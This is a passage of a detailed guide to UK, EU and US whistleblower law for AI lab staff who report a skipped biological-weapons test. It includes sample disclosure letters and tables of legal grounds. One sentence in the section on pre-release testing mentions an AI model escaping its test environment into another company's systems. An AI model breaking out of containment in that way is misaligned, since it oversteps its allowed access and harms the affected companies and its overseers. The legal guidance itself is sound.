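The researcher must report facts, not just complain. In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a hospital, where "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" conveys information, while "you are not complying with health and safety requirements" is only an allegation. Employers then began to argue that anything phrased as an allegation fell outside the Act.

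The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement can be both an allegation and information. It must have enough factual content, and be specific enough, to be capable of showing one of the listed types of wrongdoing. The context can supply some of the detail, as when someone complains about health and safety while pointing at a dirty hospital ward. Kilraine, who worked in education for the council, still lost. One of her letters complained of numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards her but did not describe them.

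"Our safety culture is broken" would therefore probably fail, while "We started using the model on Monday without running the biology test" would pass. "We haven't done this one" might also pass if it was a reply to an email listing the required tests. A question such as "has anyone run the biology test?" is riskier, because the company can say that the researcher was asking for information, not giving it.

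Under the Act, drawing the managers' attention to the skipped test counts as a disclosure even though they already know about it. A spoken report counts too, but the researcher would find it much harder to prove two years later.

### Which kinds of wrongdoing count?

The original list covers crime, breach of a legal obligation, miscarriage of justice, danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. Sexual harassment was added on 6 April 2026, according to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

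Danger to health or safety is the obvious category for most AI risks, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. In LawAI's bioweapon example, an employee in Britain could rely on the danger alone. The person in danger can be a member of the public, and under the Act the wrongdoing can happen in the UK or elsewhere.

Nobody has been hurt yet, so the researcher has to show that people are already in danger or are "likely" to be.

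### How likely must the danger be?

The leading case on "likely" is *Kraus v Penna* (2003). A consultant advising on redundancies warned that the company could face claims for unfair dismissal if it went ahead. The appeal tribunal held that for a breach to be "likely", the information must tend to show that it is probable, or more probable than not. The consultant lost because he had said only that the company "could" break the law.

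Suppose the researcher reasonably believes there is a 60% chance that the untested model will contribute to someone's death or serious injury. That belief meets even the strict test in *Kraus*. If the researcher instead puts the chance at 10%, and *Kraus* applies directly to the harm, the report fails the test, even if the harm would be an epidemic. A report of a 60% chance that a colleague will trip over a cable would pass. Most people would think the report about the epidemic more important, and people who work on catastrophic risks mostly deal with probabilities well below 50%.

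The wording of the Act gives the researcher a good answer, because the test is whether someone's safety is likely to be "endangered", not whether they are likely to be hurt. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend endangers other people even if the road is clear nine times out of ten. *Kraus* was about a breach of law, which either happens or doesn't, so a tribunal could accept its reading of "likely" and still find that a 10% chance of death is itself a danger.

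How well this works depends on what the 10% means. If tests have shown that the model gives real help with weapons, and there is a 10% chance that someone will use it that way, people are in danger in the ordinary sense. But the researcher doesn't know whether the model can give that help, so the company could reply that there is a 90% chance that no danger exists. A skipped test is therefore harder to report on this ground than a failed one, which gives a company a perverse reason not to test.

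A criminal case on safety law offers limited guidance. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), prosecutors said that the museum had exposed the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease through poorly maintained cooling towers. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction even though nobody had proved that the bacteria escaped, because "risk" meant the possibility of danger. A company that hasn't checked its model is in a similar position. But the judges were interpreting the word "risks", and the company would argue that "endangered" requires more.

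The researcher could also argue that *Kraus* was wrong. In *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), the House of Lords read "likely" in disability law as "could well happen", which doesn't require a probability above 50%. The Court of Appeal could adopt that meaning for safety reports, but a researcher deciding now whether to report can't rely on that.

### Could another category serve better?

A breach of a legal obligation avoids the problem if it has already happened. The researcher then reports that the company had to run the test and didn't, and the chance of harm hardly matters. The law in question doesn't have to be British. Several obligations might apply:

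- The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks created by their business. Regulations from 1999 also require them to assess those risks. These duties are broad enough to cover an AI company, though regulators have mostly used them for physical hazards.
- California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, including for models they use internally. If the parent's framework promised the test, skipping it may have broken Californian law.
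- The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them.
- A contract with a customer may promise that the company tests every model.

A report can be protected even if the researcher is wrong about the law. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer reported a colleague for what he took to be criminal incitement. The employer argued that the colleague's remarks did not amount to that offence. The Court of Appeal held that a reasonable belief was enough, even if it was mistaken.

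The belief must still be about a legal duty. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), the appeal tribunal said that conduct can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without breaching a legal obligation. Many AI safety promises are voluntary, including the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't unlawful in itself, so the researcher should look for a statute or contract that makes the promise binding.

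If managers told customers or investors that the test took place, the researcher could report suspected fraud. Concealment is of limited use as a ground for reporting because a company that never ran a test has no results to hide, though it could hide that it broke a legal duty to run one.

| What the researcher reports | 10% chance of harm | 60% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to safety, if "likely" refers to the harm itself | Fails | Passes |
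| Danger to safety, if exposure to a risk is enough | Probably passes for a known dangerous ability, uncertain for a suspected one | Passes |
| The company has already breached a legal duty to test | Passes | Passes |
| Managers lied to customers about the test | Passes | Passes |

The table assumes the researcher's beliefs are reasonable. A report can rely on several grounds, and it would be unwise to choose only one.

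### What makes a belief reasonable?

The researcher must hold the belief, and a tribunal must think it reasonable for someone in their position. Experts must meet a higher standard. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg* (2011), the appeal tribunal gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a simple operation. A lay observer might reasonably suspect negligence, but an experienced surgeon who knows the risks and what happened during the operation might not.

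A member of the testing team knows first-hand that the test didn't happen. An engineer who heard at lunch that it was skipped should ask that team before making a report, in case another group ran the test. An expert should also be ready to explain any estimate of the danger. Earlier models' results, the new model's improvement in biology and the number of people who can use it are much better evidence than a feeling that AI is moving too fast.

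The Act doesn't require the researcher to put a percentage in the report, but if a barrister later asks for one, the researcher must answer honestly.

Since 2013, a report has not had to be made in good faith to be protected, but a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25% if it finds that it was not. A researcher who reports the skipped test out of dislike for the manager responsible can therefore still be protected.

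### Is the report in the public interest?

Parliament added the public interest condition in 2013, mainly to exclude private disputes about a worker's own contract. The leading case, *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), shows that the condition can be easy to meet. A senior manager at an estate agency said the agency had misstated its accounts by £2–3 million to reduce commission for about 100 managers, including him. The Court of Appeal held that he could reasonably believe his disclosure was in the public interest, even though he was most concerned about his own pay.

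The government's guidance *Whistleblowing* lists the four factors from that case: how many people the report helps, how important the affected interest is and how badly the wrongdoing affects it, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who was responsible. All four favour a report that a large developer deliberately skipped a test for weapons capability.

The researcher could still create a problem by mixing the report with a personal grievance. If the researcher writes three pages about a missed promotion and one line about the test, the company will say the matter was private. The researcher can avoid this argument by putting the report and the grievance in separate letters.

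A report that meets the tests so far might read:

> On 2 November the company began using its new model for internal engineering work. Our published safety framework requires a biological-weapons test before any internal use. I am on the team that runs the test. We have not run it, and our manager told us on 29 October that we would not. The previous model gave partial help on four of the ten tasks, and the new one is much better at biology. About 900 people can use it. I believe this endangers the public and that the company has breached its legal duties to assess risks and follow its framework. Please tell me by 11 December whether the company will run the test.

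It contains nothing that would help someone misuse the model, and it doesn't criticise anyone's competence.

### Reporting inside the company

A report to the employer is the easiest kind to protect because it doesn't have to meet any further conditions. Telling a line manager normally counts. If the researcher reasonably believes the Californian parent company is mainly responsible, they can report to it instead. A worker can also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice, and the lawyer can help word the next report.

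If an employer's procedure allows reports to an outsider, such as a hotline company, the Act treats a report made that way as a report to the employer. An AI developer could therefore name the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, in its whistleblowing policy. Staff could then report safety concerns to the institute and qualify for protection as easily as if they had told their manager, without any change in the law.

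### Is there a regulator for AI safety reports?

The researcher can report to a regulator under the easier rules only if the regulator is a prescribed person, meaning one listed in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*. The researcher must also reasonably believe that the problem falls within the regulator's listed remit, and that the information and any allegations are substantially true. Ministers can change the list without a new Act of Parliament.

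Until 2026, the list named nobody for AI safety in general, and the AI Security Institute wasn't on it. The *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) made the latest changes to the list. Ministers signed it on 28 April, and it took effect on 2 June. The government's note on the list, *Whistleblowing*, says the order added some bodies and changed the remits of others, but doesn't name them or mention AI. Anyone planning a report should check the current list on the day they send the report.

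Other regulators can receive parts of an AI concern:

| What the worker knows | Prescribed person | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's work endangers the public | The Health and Safety Executive, or the local council for many office-based businesses | Neither normally inspects AI models |
| The company trained a model on personal data unlawfully | The data protection regulator | The concern must involve personal data |
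| A chatbot or social network breaks online safety rules | Ofcom, the communications regulator | The Online Safety Act must cover the service |
| The company misled consumers about its testing | The Competition and Markets Authority | The company must have misled or harmed consumers |
| Managers defrauded investors on a large scale | The Serious Fraud Office | The fraud must be serious or complex |

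Ofcom's role comes from *Amendments to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, which added services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023. A report to Ofcom could suit an employee who knows that a public chatbot shows illegal material to children, but not the London researcher, whose company has not released the model to customers.

The safety regulators are the closest match for the skipped test. The researcher might have to send a report about biological weapons to a local council department. A tribunal could well accept that the researcher reasonably thought the matter fell within the council's remit, but the department, which also inspects restaurant kitchens, might not know what to do with the report.

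MPs are also prescribed persons, but only for matters within another body's listed remit. If no listed body covers a concern, telling an MP doesn't count as reporting it to a prescribed person.

If the AI Security Institute isn't on the list, a confidential report to its experts has to meet the same stricter conditions as a report to a newspaper. The researcher could more easily show that telling the institute was reasonable, but they would usually still have to report internally first or show why they couldn't. Adding the institute to the list would remove this requirement.

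A prescribed person doesn't have to investigate every report. According to the guidance, the response can range from one follow-up call to a large investigation. Most prescribed persons must publish yearly figures on how many reports they received and how many they decided to act on, without details that would identify the whistleblower or the employer. The researcher may therefore never learn from these figures what happened to their own report.

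### What can a whistleblower claim?

A worker can claim for detriment, the Act's term for harm short of dismissal, and an employee can also claim for dismissal. The two claims follow different rules, which affects how a case should be run.

| | Detriment | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any worker | Employees |
| Role the report must have played | A material influence on the decision | The only or main reason |
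| Usual deadline, for events since 1 October 2026 | Six months | Six months |
| Compensation | Financial loss without a cap, plus injury to feelings | Financial loss without a cap |
| Interim relief | No | Yes, within seven days |

An employer facing a detriment claim has to show why it acted as it did. In a dismissal claim, the burden of proof depends on how long the employee has worked there. Under *Kuzel v Roche Products* (2008), an employee with enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal only has to produce some evidence that the report was the reason for the dismissal, and the employer must then prove its own reason. An employee with less service has to prove that the report was the main reason. The shorter service requirement from January 2027 will therefore help many recent recruits at AI companies.

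Employers often say they objected to the whistleblower's behaviour, not the report. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), an internal auditor correctly warned that a legal document was inadequate. The bank dismissed her because of how she had questioned a colleague's professional awareness. The Court of Appeal accepted that this conduct was separate from her report, and she lost her whistleblowing dismissal claim. The researcher should therefore write that nobody ran the test and leave out any opinion of the manager who cancelled it.

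Tribunals can reject a false explanation for a dismissal and identify the real reason. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's report by falsely claiming that her work was poor. Another manager believed the claim and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the report was the real reason for the dismissal.

Individual managers can be liable too. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), two directors of an oil company had to pay compensation personally for their part in dismissing its chief executive. Knowing this may deter a senior manager from joining a campaign against a whistleblower.

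Interim relief could be the most valuable remedy, because hearings can take years. A dismissed employee asks the tribunal for a quick ruling on whether the whistleblowing claim is likely to succeed. Under *Taplin v Shippam* (1978), "likely" here means a "pretty good chance", which tribunals treat as well above 51%. If the employee wins this ruling and the company won't take them back, it must keep paying them until the case ends. On a salary of £150,000, with a hearing two years away, that comes to £300,000 before tax. The employee normally keeps the money even if they later lose.

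But the employee must apply for interim relief within seven days of the job ending. Someone dismissed on Friday 4 December has until Friday 11 December. That leaves little time to find a lawyer and gather evidence, so anyone who expects to lose their job over a report should prepare beforehand. Employees must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before making other claims, but not before applying for interim relief on a dismissal.

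If the company in the earlier share example dismissed the researcher at month 30, the researcher could also claim for the $180,000 of units due to vest over the next 18 months. The tribunal would consider how long the researcher would otherwise have stayed and what they could earn elsewhere. If they quickly found a similar job with new equity, they might recover little of that amount.

### What might the 2026 consultation change?

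On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on the whistleblowing rules in the Employment Rights Act. It had planned to open it in the summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). The consultation page, *Whistleblowing*, asks for views on how the rules are working and on options for reform. Its summary does not mention AI or NDAs. Anyone can respond online or by email until 8 January 2027.

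*Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, an earlier study for the government, collected suggestions for change from the literature and from its participants. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* gives its publication date as July 2025. Two changes would particularly help people who work on AI. A wider definition of "worker" could protect independent consultants who test models, and a prescribed person for AI safety would give staff an obvious regulator to report to.

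Neither change would settle the 10% problem, but Parliament could do so by adding "or exposed to a significant risk" to the health and safety ground. The word "significant" would exclude trivial dangers, and the worker's belief would still have to be reasonable. These limits would address companies' possible objection that workers would report every remote danger.

Some campaigners want an independent body to help whistleblowers directly. UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* describes a bill by Gareth Snell, a Labour MP, to create one. The office would have set standards, given advice, directed investigations and ordered redress for people who suffered harm. It could have helped AI employees who had no obvious regulator to report to, though it would still have needed technical experts. The bill lapsed when the 2024–26 parliamentary session ended. Bills from individual MPs rarely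 pass without government support.

The October consultation also covers a plan for the Serious Fraud Office to pay people who report economic crime. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that an independent review had recommended consulting on rewards, together with new offences of harassing whistleblowers and knowingly making false reports. The government is asking who should qualify and whether to cap the payments. A person could qualify wherever they live, so an employee of the Californian parent might be paid for reporting a fraud that the office can investigate.

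The researcher would not earn a reward for reporting the skipped test alone, because skipping it isn't an economic crime. They might earn one for reporting that the company had raised money by telling investors it tested every model, if managers knew this was false. Some AI staff would then have a financial reason to look for fraud but not to report more dangerous conduct.

In City AM's *'Moral hazard'* (2026), Jo Mackie of the law firm Michelmores calls the scheme "fundamentally flawed" because people will always question a paid whistleblower's motives. Other lawyers worry about how juries would view such a witness and whether rewards would damage trust inside companies. A defence lawyer would certainly raise the payment at trial, but documents showing what managers told investors would carry the same weight whoever supplied them.

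A whistleblower who receives a reward doesn't necessarily lose employment protection. The Serious Fraud Office is a prescribed person, and the Act doesn't forbid reporting to prescribed persons for personal gain. It does forbid wider disclosures for personal gain, such as those to the press, but tribunals must ignore any reward payable under a statute.

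## When does EU law protect a report to an employer or regulator?

EU law mainly protects people who report breaches of EU law, so the Dublin colleague, who also knows about the skipped test, needs to identify which rule the company broke. Since August 2026, the obvious candidate has been the EU AI Act, which requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models.

### How the AI Act brings in the whistleblowing directive

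Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblowing directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows. Until it took effect on 2 August 2026, people who reported only a breach of the AI Act had no clear protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a European Commission warning that employers could still retaliate against staff whose reports broke a non-disclosure agreement.

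The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 87 or the Act's general start date. The law firm Steptoe reads the regulation the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

National law is a bigger problem, because a directive tells EU countries what laws to pass, and an employee normally can't rely on one alone against a private company. By April 2026 all 27 countries had passed a whistleblower law, but none fully complied with the directive, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026). The Commission had taken countries to court for being late, but not yet for passing inadequate laws.

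An annex to the directive lists the EU laws it covers. Provisions in the Digital Markets Act and several other laws added those laws to the list, but the AI Act has no such provision. In a country that copied the list into national law, a company could argue that the national law does not cover reports of AI Act violations.

The employee has a good reply, because the AI Act is a regulation and so applies in every EU country without national legislation. It also expressly extends the directive to breaches of the Act. National courts must interpret their country's law to fit EU law as far as they can. A court will probably have to settle the point.

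An employee can also argue that the AI Act is a product safety law, a category the directive has covered from the start. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI insiders, takes this view in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The argument could help people who reported before 2 August. Those who still work for the company could also send the report again.

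### Who qualifies for protection

The European Union's directive covers far more people than British law does. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers and people who work for contractors or suppliers. A consultant who tests models for several developers would therefore qualify. The directive also covers former employees, and job applicants who learned of a breach during an interview. Its ban on retaliation also protects people who help with a report, and colleagues and relatives whom the company might punish at work.

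The person reporting must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. They don't have to prove a breach, show that the report served the public interest or have good motives. But EU countries must penalise anyone who knowingly reports something false.

A report can concern a breach that has happened or is "very likely" to happen, either in the organisation where the person works or in another they deal with through work. The colleague can therefore report the Californian parent, which the AI Act probably treats as the model's provider.

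### Reporting inside the company

Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a confidential internal channel for reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and explain within another three months what they have done or plan to do.

Suppose the colleague reports the skipped test on 7 December and the company acknowledges the report on 14 December. The company then has until 14 March to respond in substance, and it could release the model long before that. It could also meet the deadline by replying that it looked into the matter and decided to do nothing.

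Private companies with fewer than 50 workers generally don't have to set up an internal reporting channel, which exempts many AI start-ups. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a developer with thousands of staff in California could have a 30-person Irish subsidiary that doesn't need one. Headcount is a poor measure of risk in AI, because a small team can remove the safeguards from a powerful model or train a specialised biology model.

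EU countries may extend the duty to smaller companies after assessing the risks of their work, particularly to the environment and public health. A government could use this power to cover small AI developers. Employees of an exempt company are still protected if they report to an authority instead.

### Going straight to an authority

The directive encourages internal reports but does not let governments make them a condition of protection. Some countries nonetheless protect people only if they first report to the institution where the wrongdoing happened, according to research by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The Whistleblowing International Network describes this research in *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*. Irish, French and German law all allow a direct report to an authority.

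The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay. It must also tell the whistleblower the final outcome of any investigation, following the procedures in national law. If it doesn't have the power to deal with the breach, it must pass the report to an authority that has that power and tell the whistleblower.

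This last duty is useful in a new field like AI because a report sent to the wrong office should still reach the right one, with some delay.

### Banned retaliation and the burden of proof

Besides threats and lost equity, the directive's ban on retaliation covers, for example, dismissal, demotion, a change of duties, a bad reference, ostracism and an unwanted psychiatric referral. It also covers blacklisting, where companies in an industry agree, even informally, not to hire someone. AI staff may need that protection because so few developers compete to hire them. If a single rival decides on its own not to hire someone, that decision is harder to challenge.

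The rule on proof may help employees more than the list does. Suppose the colleague loses access to the company's test systems on 4 January, four weeks after the report. In court, they only have to prove that they made the report and lost access. The court must then presume that the company retaliated, unless the company proves it had a good reason for removing the access.

The company's defence would probably succeed if it had closed the whole testing team, but would probably fail if it had removed only the colleague and managers could cite only a vague security concern. The colleague would not need to find an email in which someone admitted the motive.

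Employees who win their case are entitled to full compensation, and courts should be able to protect them while the case continues. Both remedies depend on national law. The Government Accountability Project found serious gaps in temporary protection, compensation and the burden of proof.

### Which AI Act duties can an employee report on?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can add others. The leading developers' main models are well above that threshold.

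These duties already apply to models that came onto the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gained its full powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

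| What the employee knows | Relevant duty | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The company released a model without testing whether it helps with weapons | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Whether other tests covered the same risk |
| Tests showed strong help with bioweapons, and the company released the model anyway | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Whether the safeguards were good enough |
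| A released model damaged a hospital's systems, and the company told nobody | Record and report serious incidents | Whether the harm was serious enough |
| Hundreds of staff can copy the model's weights | Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | What counts as adequate |
| The company passed the training threshold and did not tell the Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks | How to count the calculations |

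The second row resembles LawAI's example of a release that California's general whistleblower statute might not cover because it broke no law. In the EU, the same release would probably breach the AI Act, so an employee could report it.

### Models that the company uses only internally

The London and Dublin pair have a harder problem because their company has not released the model. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places the model on the EU market. Koivula and Koch warn that this makes protection uncertain for reports about internal use.

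The colleague could argue from the Act's introductory text, under which a model counts as being on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service can include supplying it for the company's own use in the EU, so the company may have done this if engineers in Dublin use the model through an internal coding assistant.

The same passage exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, without explaining how to reconcile the two statements.

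The company could respond that introductory text can't create duties that the Act's articles don't contain. It could also point out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Engineers who use one model to build the next are arguably doing research and development.

To be protected, the colleague needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the report fell within the directive, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Those grounds are easier to show when specialists call the law unclear. A short note from a lawyer, written before the report, would be good evidence that the belief was reasonable.

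### Research and testing before release

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The AI Omnibus kept this exemption. An employee who thinks a laboratory experiment on an unreleased model is reckless will therefore struggle to show a breach of the Act.

The exemption gives less protection to a company that is about to release the model. If the launch is set for 18 January and the company has cancelled the only weapons test, an employee can report that a breach is very likely without waiting for the launch. A dated launch plan and a test schedule showing the cancellation would make the report much stronger.

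Other laws might cover an accident during testing. If a model escapes from a test environment and enters another company's systems, as an OpenAI model did with Hugging Face, an employee might be able to report a breach of EU rules on network security or personal data, which the directive also covers. Whether they can depends on what the model did and which company had a legal duty to prevent it.

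### Defence work and classified information

The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The directive's protection from liability does not override national rules on classified information. An employee who reveals classified test results could face prosecution even if the results show that the model is dangerous.

Many developers sell similar models to governments and the public. If a company skipped a test on both versions, an employee could report what they know about the commercial model and leave out the defence version. Before sending anything, they should ask a lawyer whether the facts about the two versions can be separated. The lawyer may need security clearance to hear the details.

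### Dangers that break no rule

The directive covers some technically lawful conduct, because its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. If a company chose a weapons test it knew was obsolete in order to record a pass, an employee could argue that this defeated the purpose of the testing duty, even if the company had completed every form. Splitting one training run between two subsidiaries to stay below the threshold would be another example.

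The directive does not cover a danger that no EU rule addresses. A specialised model that designs viruses, for instance, may not count as a general-purpose model. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions, warns in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that people may be unsure of their rights, and less willing to report, when protection depends on which area of EU law a report concerns. This seems particularly likely in AI, where employees often notice a new danger before lawmakers do.

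The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes a little further. It says one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against staff who give authorities information about systemic risks, even if no one has broken a rule. An employee could quote this to a manager who threatens them, but the code doesn't give employees a right to sue.

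### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, as can people connected to certain AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, even when they answer questions or follow the report's progress through a secure inbox.

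The office promises encryption and restricts who can read the reports. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, says that three designated staff members receive them and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

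If only four people knew that the company had skipped the test, managers could guess who made an anonymous report as soon as the AI Office asked for the results. The directive protects people who report anonymously if the company later identifies them, so it makes sense to keep a private record of the report and its reference number.

The tool also accepts reports that the directive does not protect. At its launch, the Commission welcomed information on any activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who reports a danger that broke no rule could be protected only by the office's promise of confidentiality.

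The tool is easy to confuse with a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which requires a name and contact details and excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. An employee who used that form to report the skipped test would give up their anonymity, and the office would not accept the complaint.

### Is a report to the AI Office as safe as one to a national authority?

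The directive protects people who report a covered breach to the AI Office. The office is part of the European Commission, and Article 6(4) protects people who report to an EU institution, body, office or agency on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. Irish law also provides for reports to EU bodies.

Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection when countries had not yet adapted their laws to the AI Act. Their view still has some merit, because an employee who suffers retaliation would sue in a national court under national law. The directive's deadlines and confidentiality rules also bind national authorities, whereas AIWI says the AI Office adopted the confidentiality standards voluntarily.

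The AI Office can act on a report about a general-purpose model, whereas a national authority would have to pass it on, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on these models. An employee can send the same report to both, which removes most of the doubt about protection but means that a few more people will know about the report.

People outside the EU can use the tool, but the directive doesn't protect them from retaliation. A colleague in California would rely on American law. The London researcher would rely on UK law, which would probably treat a report to the AI Office like a report to a newspaper, because the office is unlikely to be on the UK's list of prescribed persons. Anonymity therefore matters more for both of them than for the Dublin colleague.

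No figures on the tool's use seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received or whether any led to an investigation. Even a good report might not result in a fine. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with the company about how it meets its duties. A precise report would still help in these discussions, because officials would know which test to ask about and the company could be fined for inaccurate answers.

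### Ireland, France and Germany

EU countries may go further than the directive, and the differences matter most when a danger breaks no EU rule.

| | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Breach of almost any legal obligation, or likely danger to health or safety | Crime, breach of French or EU law, or a threat to the general interest | Crime, some lesser offences, and breaches in listed areas of law |
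| Main outside recipients | Prescribed persons or the Protected Disclosures Commissioner | Specialist authorities or the Defender of Rights | The Federal Office of Justice, with separate offices for finance and competition |
| Free support | Transparency International Ireland's helpline and legal advice centre | The Defender of Rights and Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a coalition of 30 groups | Advice from the Federal Office of Justice and from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a charity |
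| Maximum penalty for retaliation | €250,000 and two years in prison | €45,000 and three years in prison, or €225,000 for a company | €50,000, or €500,000 for a company |

France has the best law for an employee who fears a new kind of danger, because it protects reports of "a threat to the general interest" without requiring a breach or a particular probability of harm. French courts can also order an employer to advance money for the whistleblower's legal costs. Koivula and Koch report that Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte offers legal advice and psychological and financial help.

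German law is the least certain of the three for AI staff because it relies on a list of covered laws. An employee in Berlin should check whether the list now includes the AI Act and, if it doesn't, explain in the report why the problem also concerns product safety. Employees must also state that they suffered harm because of their report before the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

None of these fines would trouble a company worth hundreds of billions of euros, but the possibility of prison in Ireland and France may worry individual managers more.

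In Ireland, an employee can ask the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment claims, for up to five years' pay. They can also ask a court for temporary protection, but must do so within 21 days of a dismissal or other retaliation, compared with seven days in the UK.

Ireland had not yet named a prescribed person for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, parts of which date from July 2025, so the Dublin colleague should check the current list. If there is still no prescribed person for AI, this would do less harm than in the UK, because Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts reports on any subject, passes them to a suitable body, and deals with them directly as a last resort. Before reporting, people can also ask the commissioner's office whether their disclosure is likely to qualify.

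In November 2026 Ireland announced a review of its whistleblowing law, which will include a public consultation and examine how the system works in practice (Loughlin 2026, *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*). AI staff could use the consultation to ask for a named recipient with the expertise to judge a report about a skipped test.

### What the Dublin colleague could report

Under Irish law, the colleague can report the skipped test on any or all of three grounds. The first is the AI Act, if they reasonably believe that its duties cover internal use or that the company is about to release the model untested. The second is a breach of California's SB 53, if the parent's published safety framework promised the test, because the Irish Act covers breaches of foreign law. The third is danger to health or safety, which raises the same difficulty with small probabilities as its British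 equivalent.

The London researcher can be protected for reporting a danger without alleging a breach of law, but may have to show that the danger is likely. The directive protects the colleague's report of a suspected breach, however small the chance of harm.

The colleague's report can use the same facts as the researcher's, with a few lines added for the AI Office and the Irish commissioner:

> Engineers in Dublin have used this model every working day since 2 November. The company plans to release it in the EU on 18 January and has not scheduled the biological-weapons test. I believe this breaches, or is very likely to breach, the duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to evaluate models with systemic risk. The test schedule and the launch plan would confirm these facts. Please do not tell the company that the report came from Dublin.

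## Which American rules reach the same companies?

American law affects the London researcher and the Dublin colleague because the Californian parent company controls their equity and may be a party to their confidentiality and exit agreements. American authorities can also investigate the parent's conduct, while a European employment tribunal mostly rules on how an employer treated someone.

### Where American protection stops

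American law gives much less protection to someone who loses a job in Europe. In *Daramola v Oracle* (2024), an employee of Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, working in Canada, reported what he thought was fraud by the American business and later sued for retaliation. The federal appeals court that covers California looked at where he worked, not where the suspected fraud took place, and held that neither federal securities law nor California law protected him.

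The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that California's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose contracts fall under Californian law. The London researcher's contract is with the British subsidiary. Moving to San Francisco on a local contract would solve that problem, but the researcher might then need a visa that depends on the employer.

If the parent's confidentiality agreement specifies Californian law, however, the researcher could argue that the parent must also accept the limits that law places on secrecy terms. That argument seems fair, but relying on it without advice from a Californian lawyer would be risky.

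Some American rules depend less on where a person works, because they restrict what companies may do to stop people from contacting a regulator.

### Rule 21F-17

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. Under its Rule 21F-17, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule.

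A company can break the rule through wording alone. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission, although the SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet as a result. Under British law, a term that blocks a protected disclosure is void, but a company pays no penalty for leaving it in its contracts.

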